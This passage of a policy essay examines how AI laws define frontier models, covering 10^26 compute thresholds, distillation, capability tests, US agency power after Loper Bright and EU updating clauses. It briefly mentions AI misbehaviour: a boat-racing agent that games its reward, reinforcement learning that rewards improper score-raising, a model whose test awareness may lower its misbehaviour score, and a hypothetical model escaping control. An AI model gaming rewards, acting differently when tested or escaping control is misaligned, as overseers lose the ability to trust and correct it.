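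Epoch AI first projected the size of each year's largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then spread compute across the other models in roughly the same pattern as since 2010. An early version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered its assumptions about investment. Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own training run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

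The thresholds are over-inclusive, but so far the burden is small. Thirty models is not many for a regulator to handle. If most of them come from the five to ten American frontier companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted, each company has three to six. A total of 235 would be a bigger problem, because by 2030 many of those models would be well behind the best ones. Even then, the revenue test would exempt small companies from the heavier state duties.

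The forecast may also be too high. Epoch AI has to estimate the compute of models whose developers keep it secret, and Anthropic now says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute of its models.

### Models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. He made the disclosure in passing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post that mainly answered an OpenAI proposal about how to slow the development of frontier models. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

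Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and its largest models could be above the threshold even if "most" are not. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that Mythos and Fable are above it and estimates the original Fable 5 at about 3×10^26. He is an outsider, and his earlier guesses for the Opus models were too high.

Under SB 53, a single Claude model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue then makes it a large one. Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently treats itself as covered. But some duties apply to each frontier model separately. A Claude model trained with 6×10^25 operations would not need its own report on release, however capable it was. If it escaped and injured someone, Anthropic would not have to report the accident as a loss of control, because that term covers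 only frontier models in the statute.

The threshold still seems to identify the right companies while missing many of their models, but Kaplan thinks it may not identify the companies for much longer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, he expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. Such a developer would never become a frontier developer under the state laws. Kaplan adds that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use enormous amounts of compute in a year without putting 10^26 operations into one model.

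### The arithmetic of efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time for the compute needed to fall tenfold is

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

Suppose that in January 2027 a model needs 10^26 operations before it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. The same ability would need about 1.7×10^25 operations by January 2028, 10^25 by that spring, and 10^24 by the summer of 2029. A state law with a fixed threshold would cover the first company to build such a model and miss nearly everyone who built one afterwards.

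The sixfold figure is an average for general ability, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate. If it fell threefold a year, the tenfold fall would take 25 months, so the threshold would still go out of date, but more slowly.

A threshold that tracks danger therefore has to fall over time. But the frontier laws are also meant to cover only the most advanced developers, and a threshold for that purpose has to rise because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI put that growth at 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. Starting from 10^26, a threshold that tracked one fixed ability would be about 5×10^23 after three years, while one that tracked the largest runs would be about 10^28, some 20,000 times higher. A fixed number cannot serve both purposes, and American legislators have not clearly said which one they intend 10^26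 to serve.

Reductions in the compute needed for training also affect plans for international agreements, some of which would rely on monitoring the computing clusters big enough to train dangerous models. The LessWrong post raises the concern that clusters too small to monitor may soon be big enough to train such models, if they aren't already. Nesov is less alarmed. He estimates that if recent improvements have cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations to train.

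### Why the same compute can produce different models

Distillation is the simplest way around a compute threshold. A developer might use 2×10^26 operations to train a large model, then 5×10^24 to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model has much of the large one's ability but still counts as a small model, because the statutes do not mention the compute used to train the large one. That makes little difference if one company trained both, since it already has the duties of a frontier developer, but a competitor that bought the answers through an ordinary account would have none of those duties. The Center for Data Innovation lists other methods with a similar effect, including pruning, in which a developer deletes the less useful weights from a finished model.

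Reinforcement learning weakens the measure in a different way. SB 53 counts its compute, so a developer cannot hide it, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for ordinary training. Kaplan's published figures suggest how much more. They compare each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text before reinforcement learning, with its score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

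| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so the loss column allows comparisons only within one company. OpenAI's first three models start from nearly the same loss but end up 22 points apart on the index, so the later stages of training must account for most of that gap. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text and worse at nearly everything the index tests. The same pattern appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the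 rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Thresholds based on training compute leave out the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models generally do better when they have longer to work through a problem before answering. A customer who pays for an hour of computing gets better work out of a model than one who pays for ten seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies together. A law that counts only training compute would treat the model the same in all of these cases.

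### What a threshold is still good for

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter for deciding which developers must check their models for danger, not as a test of whether a model is dangerous. Compute suits this purpose because developers know how much a model will use before there is a finished model to test. A threshold also lets the great majority of developers tell whether they are covered without hiring lawyers. Anthropic has argued for limiting transparency rules to established frontier developers for this reason.

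A compute threshold used as a first filter should catch too many models rather than too few. An unnecessary safety report costs a company some money, but a dangerous model that nobody had to test may go unnoticed until someone uses it. The EU's threshold fits this principle better than the American one because it is ten times lower, and a developer above it can still argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

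In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that American law also use the 10^25 compute threshold. The rules would cover developers that train models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), these tests would probably cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

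The proposal would cover the first of the two companies compared earlier, which had $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 4×10^25 operations, if enough of that revenue came from AI. The second, which had little revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, would be covered only if it spent more than $1 billion a year. The proposal would also place duties on any large competitor that trains efficiently, so it isn't purely a sacrifice for Anthropic. The December disclosure still makes it look sensible, because a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses models that its drafters would surely have wanted to include.

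A threshold of 10^25 would last about 15 months on the sixfold estimate. Some of the Claude models that used "considerably less" than 10^26 may already be close to 10^25, though Anthropic has not said. Repeatedly lowering the threshold would eventually cover many models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025, most of them too minor for its list of notable models.

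Under the financial tests, a university laboratory with a model above 10^25 operations would still be exempt. But once those tests determine most of who is covered, the compute threshold mainly excludes large companies that build only small models. The rule is otherwise close to the company-based one that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. Neither rule would cover a small company's cheap distilled model. Anthropic's framework asks developers to monitor for distillation and report it.

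### Capability tests as legal triggers

If compute is a poor stand-in for ability, a law could measure ability directly, for example by pretraining loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not go past each one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss is a single number that improves steadily and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki proposed voluntary limits, but a legislature could use the same measure to define a frontier model.

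Kaplan's objections would apply to a legal definition too. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers never see it. And a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by improper means.

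In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 misbehaved less than the much smaller Haiku 5.5, scoring 2.67 against 3.19 on a scale where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could explain some of the difference.

A legal limit on loss would require every developer to measure it in the same way on an agreed body of text, because the two companies' published loss figures cannot be compared. The relation between loss and ability may also shift. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The measured capabilities of OpenAI's models did not improve faster to match, and researchers disagree about why.

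A score on finished models is harder to fake. A company could look weaker on a broad index only by selling a worse product or lying, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the lie. He would keep loss as an early warning and add such an index, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI contributes to AI research. Scores still depend on how the tester runs the model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so its comparison is uneven.

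General ability is still not the same as danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct test. For biological weapons, testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. This is much closer to what legislators worry about than any count of operations. But the test is slow and expensive, and the result depends on which novices and steps the testers choose.

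If a costly test decides whether the law applies, a company would have to run the test to find out whether it was required to run it. The law needs a cheaper way to determine who must run the test, and the obvious candidates are compute and spending.

Benchmarks, an alternative to compute thresholds, are becoming less useful for showing that AI risks are low. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that frontier companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some upper limit. A test cannot show this if the model gets a nearly perfect score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, considers capability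 evaluations "not on track" for the role that governance plans expect of them.

Tests that have become too easy are tolerable for deciding which models a law covers, but much worse for granting exemptions. Suppose a law covers every model that scores above 80% on a set of hacking problems. When the problems become easy, the law covers more models than it needs to, but the regulator can take its time replacing the problems. Now suppose a law exempts any model whose developer can show that it is harmless. Once every model scores highly on the old tests, developers can't use them to show harmlessness, and the regulator must either stop granting exemptions or grant them on weak evidence.

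Under the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the federal government already uses a capability benchmarking process to designate a "covered frontier model" for voluntary testing. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the process may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to designate. The administration does not plan to publish the thresholds.

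Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, since a detailed hacking test would help hackers, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. But secrecy gives up the main advantage of the 10^26 threshold, which is that a company can look it up. A rule that companies can't look up is inconvenient in a voluntary scheme and would be unfair in a law with fines.

### Defining the frontier by comparison

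A law could instead define a frontier model by comparison with other models. The EU AI Act does this by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A simpler rule could cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI's projections suggest that this would keep the group small. It expected about 11 models to qualify in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56, compared with 235 above the fixed threshold.

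A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run can exempt models whose capabilities have not changed. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, one wasteful developer training a model with 3×10^27 operations would raise it to 3×10^26, probably exempting nearly every Claude model at once. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret and outsiders have estimated poorly. Confidential reports to an agency could solve that problem, but they would not help a developer planning a run, which cannot know what its competitors are about to train.

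Comparing models' capabilities avoids the wasteful-developer problem but brings back the difficulty of measuring them. A relative definition also stops covering older models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone make a virus in 2027 will still be able to do so in 2029, when better models have appeared and it no longer counts as advanced. By then, more people will probably be able to run it. A relative definition therefore suits duties meant to give regulators early notice of new abilities, but it is a poor fit for protections against misuse, which should last as long as the danger does.

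The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the relevant dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Anthropic's framework allows for a capability threshold later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Both proposals are reasonable if a simple filter still determines which developers must be tested and the test results determine which heavier duties apply. However, developers below the filter would never be tested.

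California may reduce its reliance on the threshold. In November 2026 its government published recommendations that include state baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing at every stage of a model's life (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The baseline standards would cover the cheap and capable models that a threshold misses, but also the startups that legislators raised the revenue test to protect.

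## Who may update a definition, and how quickly

Every definition discussed so far, including California's 10^26 threshold, will eventually need correcting. Lawyers who favour technology-neutral drafting expect judges to fit general words to new machines. Those who write rules for frontier models expect a legislature or an agency to keep updating the threshold. Either approach fails if nobody has the power to correct the definition, or if whoever has it takes too long.

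### How judges read old words

Courts start with the ordinary meaning of a law's words, read them in context and ask what the legislature was trying to achieve. British judges also treat statutes as generally "always speaking", so their words can cover inventions Parliament could not have foreseen. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court defended this rule on the practical ground that Parliament cannot keep amending most of its laws. But the rule has limits, and in the same judgment the Court refused to treat the digital edition of *The Times* as a "newspaper" under a tax exemption that it had to read strictly.

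In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London applied the rule to an AI model. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion was trained partly on Getty's pictures. The training took place outside the UK, so Getty relied on parts of a 1988 copyright act that forbid importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article.

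Stability replied that an article is a physical object. The act does not define "article", but it treats storing a work electronically "in any medium" as copying it. In 1988 the medium would have been something like a floppy disk. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith saw cloud storage as a newer form of such a medium, and held that an article could be intangible.

Getty still lost this part of the case. An infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, at least for a moment, and the judge found that the weights never had. One expert pointed out that the training images took up about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of its photographs, but in the Munich case against OpenAI the chatbot could reproduce the lyrics, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to.

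The judge also held that downloading the weights would count as importing them, but using the model through a website would not, because the model stays on servers abroad. The US Commerce Department had drawn a similar line for exports in its old opinions on cloud software, but abandoned that line when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Permission to appeal was granted in December 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

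British judges are more cautious about extending a law to something new when the law is restrictive or the new thing differs in kind from what Parliament had in mind. They cannot fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done. That caution would count against reading "agent" in a criminal statute to include AI software.

### What American agencies may still decide

Congress often leaves the details of a definition to an agency. From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the doctrine violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how people challenge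 them. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) traces the ruling to the premise that every statute has a single best meaning, however obscure its wording. On that view, a judge's job is to find that meaning, and the agency's opinion counts only as far as it persuades the judge.

Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with an energy efficiency law that covers any "small electric motor". In 2010 the Energy Department defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above one horsepower is not small. The court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. A judge today would probably choose the better of the two definitions.

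A frontier AI law could produce the same dispute every year. Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency would want to publish the equivalent amount of compute for 2027, then for 2028. Unless the law directed the agency to publish these figures, a developer could challenge each one in court.

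Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would take a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain the development of AI. Bullock and colleagues think she overstated this, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. They are right, but the instruction has to be broad enough. An agency authorized to update a compute figure might not be allowed to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a useful one.

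*Loper Bright* makes it harder for an agency to stretch or fix an old definition. It may have the least effect on export controls, where agencies have stretched definitions most boldly, because export control decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review.

The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, is another limit. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, think that an agency's definition of frontier AI could plausibly count as such a matter.

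President Trump had imposed tariffs by reading broad power into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" importation during an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to regulate importation does not include tariffs. Six of the nine justices agreed that the text did not allow them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Only three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, while the others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

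The ruling should encourage a developer who receives an order like the one against Fable 5, since "export" is also a general word that officials applied to something new. The timing is less encouraging. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided. The first of these tariffs had taken effect a year earlier. A developer in the same position could lose a year's sales before winning its case, and by then its model would be out of date.

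Congress can avoid most of these disputes by delegating clearly. It must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this test is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down laws only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want to tighten it. If they succeed, a law directing an agency to define "frontier model" might also have to state the definition's purpose.

### How long a rule takes

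An agency with clear authority must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them, and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier collect estimates of the whole process that range from six months to over four years, with averages of 1.5 years at the Transportation Department and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration.

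These times are long compared with the pace of AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 15-fold in 1.5 years and more than 500-fold in 3.5. A fixed threshold proposed at the start of an average rulemaking would probably be obsolete by the time it was published. Changing one number might go faster than an average rule, though nobody has tried it with a binding compute threshold for AI.

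Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps if they have "good cause". One agency that set weekly limits on sales of certain crops relied on this exception for decades because it could not predict the market a month ahead. Congress can also set a shorter procedure by law, or let the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

The Commerce Department took this last route with AI chips. In October 2022 it required a licence to sell the most advanced ones to China. Nvidia then redesigned two of its chips to fall just inside the limits and kept selling. On 17 October 2023 the department announced a rule that covered the redesigned chips, and it took effect within a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip again she would control it "the very next day". Commerce acted almost as fast as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, but it published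 this rule and applied it to every exporter.

### Clauses that plan for change

The EU's AI Act grants the strongest updating power of the frontier AI laws. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, as technology changes. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes less essential parts of an EU law without a new vote on the law. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. They can accept or reject the Commission's text but not rewrite it. Either can also take the power away. The threshold is still the 10^25 that legislators chose, so nobody knows how quickly the procedure would work in practice.

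California gave no official the power to update its definition. Under SB 53, the legislature decides whether to act on the technology department's yearly advice, which is first due by 1 January 2027. New laws there normally take effect the January after they pass. If a legislator introduced a bill to lower the threshold in January 2027, the change would probably apply from January 2028. New York and Illinois would each have to change their own laws.

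The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by having a state agency set the compute figure by regulation from January 2027. If the agency missed that date, the original figure would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost condition.

Legislators sometimes use a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. This suits laws that give power to the government. Congress attached expiry dates to several of the surveillance powers it created after September 11, and the one officials had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed in 2020 when Congress did not renew it. The neutral definition of a pen register had no expiry date and is still in force. If a safety duty has an expiry date, companies can escape it just by preventing a vote. SB 1047's arrangement is better for safety duties because the old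 rule continues if officials do nothing.

The Center for Data Innovation wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a moving definition in consultation with industry. How easily that definition could be updated depends heavily on its legal form. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that when an agency's regulation refers to an outside standard, it must name a particular version, so it cannot follow later revisions automatically. Congress, however, can adopt future versions in advance. Its definition of "drug", for example, refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work that a private organisation keeps revising.

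Congress could therefore define a frontier model as any model that meets the centre's current standard. This would probably be the fastest lawful method and would give companies a published text to consult. It would also let an office of technical specialists, after consulting the companies concerned, change who has legal duties without a vote or a public comment period. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the centre to publish its reasons, or by keeping a power to object like the one in the EU.

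### When the measure itself stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses a concept from AI safety research to explain why definitions go wrong. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for scoring points as a stand-in for what they wanted, assuming that it would score by racing. The agent found that it could score more by circling one spot and repeatedly collecting the same bonus items, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

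Lawmakers also use proxies for what they want to regulate. A speed limit is a proxy for safe driving, although some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. The paper defines governance misspecification as what happens when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". An imperfect proxy is not necessarily misspecified. A speed limit is still a good rule because drivers and police can apply it easily, and ease of use is also the main argument for compute thresholds.

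American export controls on supercomputers are the paper's closest parallel to those thresholds. In the 1990s the government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). The limit in 1991 was 195 MTOPS.

Ordinary computers made abroad soon became much faster. American manufacturers were losing sales, and foreign buyers could get similar machines elsewhere. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, to 7,000 in 1996 and to 12,300 in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, to 85,000. The limit had risen 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling each year on average.

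By then, raising the limit could not solve the problem. Engineers had learned in the late 1990s to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could assemble as much computing power as it wanted from machines below the limit. The government nevertheless kept MTOPS for nearly seven years, though the measure no longer had much to do with the purpose of the controls. In 2006 the government changed to a weighted measure of trillions of floating-point operations per second.

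Officials changed the MTOPS threshold often but took far longer to replace MTOPS as the measure. Distillation and reinforcement learning may make training compute a less useful measure, as clusters did with MTOPS. The EU's updating power is better suited to this problem than SB 1047's, which would have let the agency change only the amount of compute.

Computer makers also had every reason to ask for higher limits. A compute threshold has to fall to keep tracking danger, but companies just below it have no reason to ask for that, since a lower one could cover them. Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold, but the current one already covers it.

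The paper's remedies include using fewer proxies, updating rules quickly, reviewing them regularly and stating a law's purpose in its text. It concedes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality, and that there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 suggests why a purpose clause might help. Congress wanted royalties from digital recorders, but that purpose appeared in a Senate report rather than in the Act's definition of a digital music recording, which left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the Ninth Circuit followed the definition even though it recognised that doing so would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

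A purpose clause can also narrow a law. If Congress had stated in the 2018 procurement act that the law was aimed at covert tampering, the D.C. Circuit majority would have found it harder to rely on a dictionary meaning of "manipulate" in the case against Anthropic.

### How long corrections have taken

The table below lists corrections from quickest to slowest. In some rows a legislature or agency rewrote the definition, and in others a judge or official changed what it covered. Starting dates are rough, because a definition can fail long before anyone notices.

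The two quickest changes received the least scrutiny, though the 2023 chip rule also took effect quickly and still set public criteria.

| Correction | Dates | Time | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce applies export law to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then withdraws | 12–30 June 2026 | 18 days | Notice, published evidence and review by other departments |
| Congress rewrites the pen register definition | September–October 2001 | About six weeks | Thorough debate and an expiry date |
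| California federal court sets aside Anthropic's designation under section 3252 | March–August 2026 | Nearly six months | Little, since both sides put evidence to a judge |
| New York narrows its frontier AI law | June 2025–March 2026 | Nine months | Accountability for distilled models |
| Commerce extends chip controls to redesigned chips | October 2022–October 2023 | One year | Public comment before the rule took effect |
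| Supreme Court rejects the emergency tariffs | February 2025–February 2026 | One year | Relief for importers while the case continued |
| Commerce removes the export entry for model weights | May 2025–November 2026 | 18 months after announcing it | Clear notice, because an entry it did not enforce stayed in the regulations |
| EU adds general-purpose models to the AI Act | November 2022–June 2024 | 19 months | Time to examine wording settled late in the talks |
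| Colorado replaces its AI act | May 2024–May 2026 | Two years | The duty on companies to prevent discrimination |
| High Court reads "article" to include cloud copies | January 2023–November 2025 | Nearly three years | Little in evidence or notice, but an appeal followed |
| OECD revises its definition of AI | 2019–2023 | Four years | A vote by any legislature; the US copy never changed |
| Congress adds aircraft to the stolen vehicles law | 1931–1945 | 14 years | Little in procedure, but the gap stayed open |
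| US replaces MTOPS for supercomputers | 1991–2006 | 15 years | Evidence, for nearly seven years, that the measure tracked danger |
| EU adds software to its definition of a product | 1985–2024 | 39 years | Little in procedure, but injured users had a weaker claim |
| American laws replace the 10^26 threshold | October 2023 onwards | Not yet done | California's first recommendations are due by January 2027 |
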